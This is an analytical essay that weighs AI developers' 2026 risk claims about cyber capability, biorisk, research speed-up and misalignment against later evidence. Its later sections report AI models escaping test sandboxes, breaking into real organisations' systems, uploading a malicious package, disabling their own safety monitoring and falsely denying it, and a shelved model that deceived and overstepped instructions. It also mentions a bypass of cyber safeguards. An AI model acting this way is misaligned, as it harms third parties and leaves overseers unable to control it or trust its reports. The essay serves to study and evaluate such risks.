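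It is harder to say whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded about 2.4 times as many serious vulnerabilities in April as the 2025 average, and 3.6 times as many in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the organisations were searching much harder than before. If an older model found one flaw for every $20,000, spending $10 million on it instead of $1 million would raise the count from 50 to 500 with no improvement in the model. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The difference is striking, but it would be stronger evidence if Mozilla had spent the same amount on both searches.

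The most awkward result for Anthropic came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already scanned the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability, a minor one, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Aisle, a security startup, claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it if the model is shown roughly where to look, but Aisle's claim is consistent with the curl result.

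The forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* identifies the main point of dispute as whether older models could do largely the same things as the new one. If they could, Anthropic had much less reason to restrict it. Epoch AI concludes that older models could do much of the work of finding flaws, but could not exploit them. The curl result does not address exploitation, on which Anthropic's decision rested heavily. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's greatest concern from its internal testing was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

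### What the partners found and patched

Outside checks support Anthropic's count of the flaws fairly well. By 22 May, according to a progress report also called Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic had separately used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had reported 6,202 vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly at six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the high or critical rating. Even so, at that rate the 6,202 reports would contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which supports Anthropic's claim to have found "thousands".

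Far fewer of the flaws had been repaired. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported that 97 of the 1,596 disclosed flaws of all severities had been patched, about 6%. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that almost none had been patched and complained that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. He also called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

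Anthropic had some reasonable explanations. The security industry usually gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and much of that time was left. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. Publishing details of unpatched flaws would also have helped attackers. For some of these flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of its description in April. Nobody can reconstruct the description from the hash, but when Anthropic reveals the description, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the company had written it by April. This makes these claims easier to check than most risk claims by AI developers.

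When Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale in June, most of the open-source flaws the company had disclosed were still unpatched. Patching may have made the largest partners' systems safer, but it can't be the main reason the risk had become acceptable.

### How quickly did other companies catch up?

Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months, counted from 2 June 2026, falls between early December 2026 and early June 2027, so it is too early to resolve. It is also loosely worded, because Anthropic did not say how many companies count as "many" or which test a model has to pass to be Mythos-class. A better version might be that by 2 June 2027 at least five other companies will have a model that equals Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index.

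The early signs support Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that OpenAI was finding "similar results" with its own coding model, according to 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026). On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates it as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic had described Mythos Preview in similar terms five months earlier. OpenAI had therefore caught up, or nearly so, earlier than Anthropic's range, but this doesn't show that many companies had.

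The forecast will deserve only modest credit if it comes true, because someone without access to Anthropic's research could have made nearly the same prediction by extrapolating the trend. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, the best models should reach its level by about November 2026, and other companies somewhat later. Epoch AI's confidence interval widens this to between July 2026 and May 2027.

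### "Scare, hype, release"

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote the best-known criticism, *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, when Fable 5 came out. He argued that Anthropic had alarmed the press, held meetings in Washington and seen its valuation jump, but two months later the world had not ended and the supposedly dangerous model was on sale with "some guardrails" added. Marcus pointed out that several people who worked on OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, were now at Anthropic, and accused them of repeating a routine of "scare, hype, release".

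Part of this misses what Anthropic had said. The company did not predict a catastrophe within two months, least of all while only vetted organisations had the model. The same observer as before thinks a model equally likely to be dangerous, with a 50% chance of causing serious harm, or nearly safe, with a 1% chance, where both chances are spread over a year of free release. Two months of free release without serious harm should lower this observer's probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to about 47%. If restricted access removes nine tenths of the risk, the probability should fall only to 49.7%. Marcus's observation that the world had survived until June was therefore almost no evidence against the warning.

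The release was also consistent with the April announcement, in which Anthropic had said it hoped to sell models of this class once it had better safeguards. The model on general sale differed from the one partners had used. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Fable 5's safeguards send certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, instead. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation for such requests. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

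Marcus's criticism of the timing is stronger. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On 2 June, it repeated that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had developed them. On 9 June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced a Mythos-class model that the company had "made safe for general use". Anthropic later explained that it had doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch, so they may have finished the work that week. But a company usually knows fairly well whether its safeguards work a week before a launch, and readers of the 2 June statement would not have guessed that a release was so near. Either the statement was already out of date when Anthropic published it, or Anthropic's standard for "strong enough" was more flexible than its wording suggested.

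The reassurance was first tested within three days. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit the flaw. When the US government learned of this, it put export controls on both new models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone on 12 June because it could not check its users' nationality. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) argued that the bypass had exposed no special capability, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

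By Anthropic's own account, the safeguards failed in a minor way and the government overreacted. This is plausible, since the government did lift the controls. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who tested the safeguards, agreed that they were extremely strong. But Anthropic's defence also slightly supports its critics' case, because it shows again that older models could already do some of the work that had alarmed people.

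### What evidence would separate the two views?

A lack of disasters is consistent with both Marcus's view that the danger was never great and Anthropic's view that restricted access, and then the safeguards, kept attackers from using the model's full abilities. Several kinds of evidence could help decide between them.

One way to test the warning is to give Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 the same programs and the same budget, then count the verified flaws each finds and the working attacks each builds. If the older models come close on both counts, the warning was inflated.

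Anthropic could also publish what its classifiers block. Thousands of serious attempts to attack real systems, from accounts with no legitimate reason to do so, would show that people wanted to misuse the model. If nearly all the blocked requests came from programmers checking their own code, the safeguards would have had little harm to prevent. OpenAI monitored forums in 2019 to answer a similar question about GPT-2, but it could only learn about attackers who discussed their plans where researchers could read them.

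Real attacks are the most direct evidence but also the hardest to interpret. In mid-November 2026, Fortune's page for Nolan's article also displayed headlines about four major US systems that broke within six days and about "rogue AI" attacking bank accounts and airline tickets. Events like these could eventually support Anthropic's warning, but an evaluator would first need to know whether the attackers used AI, which model they used, and whether an older one would have been enough. Anthropic's April warning was mainly about people misusing a model, which is a different danger from a "rogue" AI system acting against its owner's wishes.

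Estimates of total cybercrime losses are too uncertain to help much in judging these decisions. Anthropic puts the losses at perhaps $500 billion a year. If that figure could be off by 10% in either direction, even an extra $20 billion of damage from AI would fall within the margin of error. More useful measures would be how quickly attackers exploit a flaw after its discovery, and whether they target flaws that Mythos Preview had found but nobody had yet patched.

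### Do rival models provide a natural experiment?

Epoch AI reports that some sceptics used GPT-5.5 as evidence against Anthropic's warning, because it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its public launch did not lead to a catastrophe.

This is better evidence than Marcus's two months, because the public could use GPT-5.5. It is stronger still if, as Anthropic said, no company had adequate safeguards in May, because then something other than OpenAI's safeguards must explain why no catastrophe followed the launch. Perhaps few attackers had learned to use GPT-5.5, or models at that level are less dangerous than Anthropic feared.

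But GPT-5.5 only matched the early version of Mythos Preview. The version that Anthropic restricted was stronger, by about four months of progress on Epoch AI's index. A warning that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold could be right even if a slightly weaker model is harmless, although anyone who uses this excuse too often loses credibility. Glasswing may also have made GPT-5.5 less harmful, because the partners were fixing their software at the time.

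GPT-6 Astra was closer to Mythos Preview in ability, and OpenAI limited its release. In August, OpenAI paused parts of its work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing down a model specifically because of cyber concerns. The following month, OpenAI released the model first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers, but kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's caution is some evidence that the concern was not unique to Anthropic. However, the two companies read each other's announcements and have similar reasons to look responsible, so their judgments are not independent.

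The clearest test would be the release of an equally capable model that anyone could download and run without the developer's filters. If attacks rose sharply in the following months, Anthropic's warning would look right. The warning would be hard to defend if they didn't, unless patching had made a large difference by then.

Restricting Mythos Preview was reasonable even though the claim about harm is unresolved, because the delay was short and defenders could use the model in the meantime. However, the argument that a release can't be undone is weaker here than it was for GPT-2. OpenAI could not take GPT-2 back once people had downloaded it, but Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls and switched off Fable 5 for everyone in June. Attackers would still know about any flaws they had discovered before a shutdown.

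### Why GPT-6.1 Astra can hardly be scored

OpenAI's September decision was about a different kind of risk. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due in October, and OpenAI expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relied on a Wall Street Journal report. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the reasons. The model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and, without checking back with people, went beyond what they had asked it to do.

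Outsiders can't tell from events whether this warning was right, because the public never used the model and there is no record of harm or safe use to check. With Mythos Preview, about 50 partners and a government institute could at least test the capability that worried Anthropic. Jain's "bar" is also OpenAI's own, and outsiders who don't know how much deception it allows can't tell how far the model fell short.

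A bank never finds out whether the loan applicants it rejected would have repaid, and outsiders have the same difficulty judging a developer's decision to hold back a model. Suppose a developer builds ten models, estimates a 2% chance of serious harm for each of eight and a 30% chance for each of the other two, and releases only the eight. Over time, outsiders can learn something about whether 2% was too low, but nothing about whether 30% was accurate. The developer's public record will be the same whether the two withheld models were dangerous or harmless.

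Some indirect checks are still possible. OpenAI could let outside evaluators run its tests on the shelved model, or ask them to judge transcripts without telling them which model produced each one. If another company released a model that deceived its users about as often, incidents with that model would be a rough guide. OpenAI's staff might also see harm if they used the shelved model internally, and Jain said the company wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as for customers. All of these checks depend on OpenAI or a rival publishing information they have little obligation to publish.

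Cancelling a nearly finished product is expensive, which suggests that OpenAI believed its own warning, but its forecasts could still be badly calibrated.

### Better evidence than in 2019

Anthropic's evidence about Mythos Preview was far better than OpenAI's about GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI had samples of fluent text and a list of partly untested fears. In April 2026, Anthropic could point to specific, long-standing flaws in important software that the maintainers had confirmed and repaired, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. There were already many attackers who would want such flaws, whereas OpenAI had to imagine a market for machine-written propaganda.

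Outsiders were also better placed to check than in 2019, when most of the evidence came from OpenAI and from partners who needed its approval to publish. AISI ran its own tests and published the results, along with the tests' limitations. Epoch AI could compare the model with a trend based on many earlier models, although several of the scores it used came from the developers.

Predictions of harm improved much less. Like OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic gave no probability in 2026, and its warning that harm "could be severe" is no easier to resolve than OpenAI's worries about fake news. The newer warning is harder to grade in one respect, because Anthropic has kept its precautions in place. OpenAI dropped its precautions completely in November 2019, so anyone could see what happened next. In October 2026, Anthropic reorganised access to its strongest cyber capabilities into three tiers, but security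 professionals still have to apply.

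## Have developers' risk statements at launch been tested by what followed?

Developers usually release their models rather than hold them back, and they publish a risk claim with each one, often in the system card. Because people then use the models, these claims should be easier to check than OpenAI's verdict on GPT-6.1 Astra, but most concern rare catastrophes, and their wording is often consistent with any outcome. The reasons behind the claims are easier to test, and several have turned out to be wrong.

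### Biological weapons: a warning with a date

In July 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to a US Senate subcommittee that AI tools could already supply some of the specialised knowledge needed for a biological attack, though incompletely and unreliably. He said that if progress continued, there was a substantial risk that AI would supply all the missing pieces within two to three years. He warned that many more people could then carry out large-scale attacks unless safeguards were in place.

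That period ended in July 2026. The forecast could come true without an attack, since Amodei was describing what AI would make possible. It would be wrong if the best models of mid-2026, with their safeguards removed, still could not help a beginner complete the difficult steps.

Even then, the forecast is hard to score because "substantial" could mean 30% or 70%. A 30% forecast would score better if the capability did not arrive, and a 70% forecast would score better if it did, so a reader can't tell which outcome would count in Amodei's favor.

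Anthropic and OpenAI both made formal decisions about this danger in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a set of filters and security measures. Its policy requires them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the safeguards because it could not rule out the possibility, as it had done for earlier models.

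In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a browser and other software, as having "High" capability in biology. OpenAI's policy defines this as the ability to give a beginner meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model could do this and described its decision as a precaution.

### What "we cannot rule it out" excludes

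Suppose a company turns on its safeguards whenever it puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 5% or more. When it announces that it "cannot rule out" the danger, outsiders learn only that its estimate is between 5% and 100%. If the model turns out to be harmless, an estimate of 5% scores 0.0025 and an estimate of 95% scores 0.90, but the company would have published the same sentence in both cases.

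That sentence describes the company's evidence, not the model, so neither a catastrophe nor ten years without incident would contradict it. Only proof that the company already had tests ruling out the danger would refute it. Anthropic's earlier claim that its previous models did not pose this danger was much easier to refute, because a single beginner who got decisive help from one of them would have disproved it.

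A long series of such statements would be somewhat easier to check. If a company said this about 40 models, and each really had at least a 5% chance of being dangerous, the chance that all 40 were harmless would be at most 13%. This assumes the models are independent, but a company's successive models have much in common.

A company can reasonably add filters even when the probability of danger is low, because filters that annoy some biologists do far less harm than an epidemic would. So the vagueness doesn't make either decision a bad one, but neither company can later cite its decision as a forecast that came true.

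### Can AI help beginners in the laboratory?

The best evidence on what models can do comes from uplift trials, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the steps in creating a biological threat. It reports that access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

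Later models helped much more with work on paper. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked small groups to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about 63% on average, compared with about 25% for those with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that, on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, beginners with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without.

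Even with a good plan, however, making a virus takes manual laboratory skill that people don't easily pick up from text. Between June and August 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether AI models help beginners with such work. The 153 participants attempted harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

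The AI group did somewhat better on most of the tasks. In cell culture, for instance, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Active Site's pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but plausible values ranged from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have helped a lot or done slight harm.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. But so few people in either group completed the whole sequence that the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect on completion. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference less than a third of the time. A real attacker might also be more persistent than a volunteer, or have some training.

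The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) asked 46 experts on biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments), to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell to about 0.4% if there were also safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

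Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level on the test after 2030. The institute found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already reached it. Those experts' forecasts were therefore at least five years too late, and Amodei's shorter timeline looks much better on this point.

Their estimates of the risk itself will take far longer to check. Ten years without such an epidemic would be 97% likely at a yearly risk of 0.3% and 86% likely at 1.5%. An observer who initially found the two figures equally plausible would still give the higher one a 47% chance after those ten years.

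Amodei was right that models would quickly acquire much of the relevant knowledge. The laboratory trial is evidence against the stronger claim that they would let beginners carry out the work, but it tested models from the start of Amodei's prediction window, and models were far more capable by the end. In an October 2026 reply, reproduced in full in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. The blocked attempts suggest that some people want this kind of help, but they do not show whether those people would have succeeded with it.

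Amodei cited a threat report in which Anthropic (2026) judges how much AI adds to an attacker's speed, scale and depth. That requires estimating what the same attacker would have achieved without AI, which is hard for a completed attack and harder for one that a filter stopped.

The filters also had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic admitted this in its August 2026 risk report. The filters did not run on contractors' chats from the first release under the new safeguards, in May 2025, until April 2026. This is evidence against any assumption in 2025 that the safeguards covered everyone who used the models. It is weak evidence of how dangerous a model without filters would be, because contractors are a small and identifiable group, and a would-be attacker can't simply sign up as one.

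### Is AI already doubling the pace of AI research?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it wrote in the system card that the effect of AI on the company's own research and development was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the overall pace of progress. It added that AI mostly sped up engineering and did much less for research judgment. AI that greatly speeds up its own development could outpace the work of making it safe, and Anthropic treats a doubling as a threshold for concern.

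A measured speed-up of two or more would refute the claim, and one of 1.9 would make "well short" misleading. But Anthropic has not published how it measures the speed-up, so outsiders have to infer it from other figures. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried this in July. He started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024.

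Researchers who produce eight times as much code don't get eight times as much research done, because they also think, read, plan and discuss. Kwa's simplest model is U = M^β, where U is the factor by which a researcher's achievements grow, M is the factor by which code output grows, and β is the share of time researchers used to spend on coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of the job.

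The answer hardly changes if coding and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. If code is of little use without more thinking, researchers shift their time away from coding. They could then produce eight times the code only if AI had made each hour of coding more than 20 times as productive, which would leave them plenty of time to think. If more code can replace other work, researchers spend most of their time coding, and AI making each hour four or five times as productive is enough to explain the figures. Across this range, U stays between about 2.75 and 2.9.

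Other assumptions change U more. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, U falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. An earlier METR trial suggested that code written with AI was perhaps 1.8 times as long, though with a wide margin of error, and correcting for this lowers U to around 2. Researchers may also produce code that is fun to make but barely useful. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and other people at METR disagree with the analysis.

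Kwa's estimate above 2 does not necessarily contradict Anthropic, because it measures how much more each researcher achieves, whereas Anthropic's claim is about overall progress, which also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from another AI researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speed-up is the researchers' speed-up raised to the power 0.55. By this rule, a researcher speed-up of 2.8 gives an overall speed-up of 1.77, and an overall speed-up of 2 would require a researcher speed-up of about 3.5.

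Anthropic made its claim at the start of April, when the latest complete figure was a 5.8-fold increase in code for the first quarter. With that figure, the same formulas give an overall speed-up of about 1.6. "Well short of" a doubling is a fair description of 1.6, but a generous one of 1.77. The result is sensitive to the share of time researchers used to spend on code, though. With the later eightfold figure, the overall speed-up passes 2 if that share was just over 60% instead of half.

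Researchers' estimates of their own productivity can't replace measurements. In March 2026, the median respondent to Anthropic's own survey reported achieving four times as much with AI. But in early 2025, METR found that software developers believed AI made them about 20% faster when it was slowing them down by about 20%. Anthropic's staff have much better tools and more practice, so the error may not be the same, but their self-reports are not enough to establish a fourfold gain.

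Anthropic's February risk report had drawn a broader conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR reviewed this part of the report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion. METR said that the survey evidence was weak and that the report neglected the speed-up that could come before AI automates research completely.

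By August, Anthropic was less confident. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company now said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products. In the same report, Anthropic updated its threshold for automated research. It may have had good reasons, but evaluators now have to check which version of the threshold each claim refers to.

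METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the models that existed on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR saw a great deal of private data for this review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help competitors.

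METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it. The April claim was therefore probably right when Anthropic made it. By July, the company was close enough to its own warning threshold that well-informed people could disagree about whether it had crossed it.

### Misalignment: from "very low" to "low"

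A model is misaligned if it acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Anthropic has several times rated the risk of misalignment leading to catastrophe, first in a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It raised the rating in August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

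| Date | Models covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier | Very low |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Models up to 15 July, including Mythos 5 | Low |

None of these ratings is numerical. Anthropic's April report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), does describe the kind of harm being rated. A model that an organisation uses heavily might tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research, and so make a later disaster more likely. Anthropic's example of a very large effect is an increase of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. Nobody could observe such an increase directly, because that would require knowing the likelihood of catastrophe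 before and after the tampering.

Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or refute. The ratings are open to that complaint, but the argument behind them is more specific. In April, Anthropic split the risk into the chance that Mythos Preview would attempt something harmful and the chance that the attempt would get past monitoring and security. It described the model as apparently the best-aligned it had released. It also reasoned that it would expect to have seen warning signs if earlier models had been pursuing dangerous goals.

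Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and wrote that processes of this standard would not be good enough for more capable models. Three days later it published a revised version, clarifying that some of its statements about the future covered only failures like those it had already found in Mythos Preview. The revision made these statements more accurate, but also harder for later events to contradict.

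### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and, in the process, hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three cases in which Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations' systems.

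In each test, the model was instructed to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated target and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

* **Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Along the way, it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.
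* **Opus 4.7** attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target in four separate runs. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
* **An unreleased research model** broke into accounts that had nothing to do with the test, believing that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised that the systems were real.

The first search had missed some records. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, asked in a follow-up letter whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic found a fourth in August while gathering records for METR. In that incident, from January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

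Anthropic also had to correct its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In a longer assessment, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own words. Its researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 incident from various points with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now blamed the model's recklessness and its habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

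Mowshowitz lists a related case in which Anthropic wrote to Congress that a configuration mistake explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later backed away from this claim.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience with Mythos 5, though it had deliberately connected the model to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Anthropic's first three incidents involved 6 runs out of about 141,000. The two rates aren't comparable, because the larger set included other models and most of its runs probably gave the models little reason to leave the test. Still, the difference shows that a low overall rate is a poor guide to how a model behaves in the situations where it is most likely to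 misbehave.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, 2026). In one, an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied doing so, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026).

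An evaluator who graded both companies at the end of June 2026 would have given them a nearly clean record, although many of the incidents had already happened. The January incident took about seven months to find, so any score for this kind of claim should stay provisional for at least that long.

### Can a developer be right for the wrong reason?

None of the incidents was a catastrophe, so Anthropic's ratings have not been disproved. METR examined the August rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and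 doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR's review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not remove anything from it. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

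Anthropic and METR agree on the rating but not on how much each reason supports it. Anthropic also relies partly on limited capability. The contents of its *Risk Report* (2026) list its argument's claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to cause harm without anyone noticing. Others are that severe and widespread hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that Anthropic's precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe.

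An example with invented numbers shows why the reasons matter. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a model attempts it, is capable of it and gets past the safeguards.

| View of the current model | Attempts it | Is capable of it | Gets past safeguards | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well behaved and well guarded | 1% | 50% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Not yet capable enough | 20% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.05% |

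The risk today is the same under both views, so a year without a catastrophe would support them equally. Suppose the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes. The risk stays at 0.05% under the first view but rises to 5% under the second. If the second view is true, a developer that holds the first will have a perfect record until a model is capable enough, and nothing in that record will show beforehand that the developer is wrong.

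A forecaster can therefore be right for the wrong reason, which happens easily in this field because capabilities change so quickly. An evaluator should give some credit for a correct rating, since the decision to release the model depended on it. But that credit shouldn't extend to the next model unless the reasons also proved correct.

Some of Anthropic's reasons have not held up well. The company admits that its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. In March, METR (2026) had raised a related doubt that the tests on Opus 4.6 might miss problems because models can notice that they are being tested. The argument that Anthropic would have seen warning signs in earlier models also looks weaker. Anthropic made this argument in April about models up to and including Opus 4.6, when it had not yet read its own record of the January break-in. That incident did not involve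 the kind of coherent, dangerous goal that the argument was about, but the company's ability to notice trouble was an important part of the argument.

Other reasons held up better. Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated with one another, tried to hide their actions or pursued goals of their own beyond the test. It also tested its newer safeguards on the three main incidents and found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all three. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated.

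### Do minor incidents count against a claim about catastrophe?

Anthropic can fairly reply that these incidents were small compared with what its ratings cover. A rating of "very low" for global catastrophe can be correct even if a model breaks into a database. The incidents also happened in tests where the models were told to attack something and the usual safeguards were switched off, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

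But the incidents are evidence about how well a company understands its models, and the risk of catastrophe depends on that. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to understand its models well, with a 0.01% risk of catastrophe, or poorly, with a 1% risk. The observer's estimate of the risk is then about 0.5%. Suppose also that a company that understands its models well has a 20% chance of an embarrassing incident like these within a year, and one that understands them poorly has an 80% chance. After such an incident, the observer should think it 80% likely that the company understands its models poorly, and should raise the estimate of the risk to about 0.8%.

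On these numbers, catastrophe looks about 60% more likely after the incident, but still unlikely. Anthropic's change in its risk rating from "very low" to "low" is reasonable and roughly matches that increase, although nobody can check the match without knowing what probabilities the two ratings stand for. The company also deserves some credit for raising the rating publicly when it could have argued that nothing had changed.

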